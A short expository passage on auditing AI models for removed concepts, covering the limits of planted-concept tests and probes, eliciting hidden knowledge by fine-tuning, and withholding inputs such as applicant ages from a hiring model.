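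However, success with one planted concept is limited evidence of success with another. The procedure restored bicycles in nearly every image but never restored the style of Monet. A planted concept is most informative when it resembles the suspected one, and the auditor can't check that resemblance when the suspected concept is unseen.

This matters most when a single case would be serious, as with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A limit on how often a probe could have missed the concept helps little then, because a single use of the knowledge may be enough to cause harm. A developer can learn more by trying to bring the knowledge out, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the model on related material. Even that can only show that the knowledge is present, or that a particular attempt failed to find it.

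Firm evidence of absence usually comes from controlling what the model receives. If a hiring model must not use applicants' ages, withholding the ages is better protection than any number of probes that fail to detect age, although graduation dates and job histories may still reveal it.
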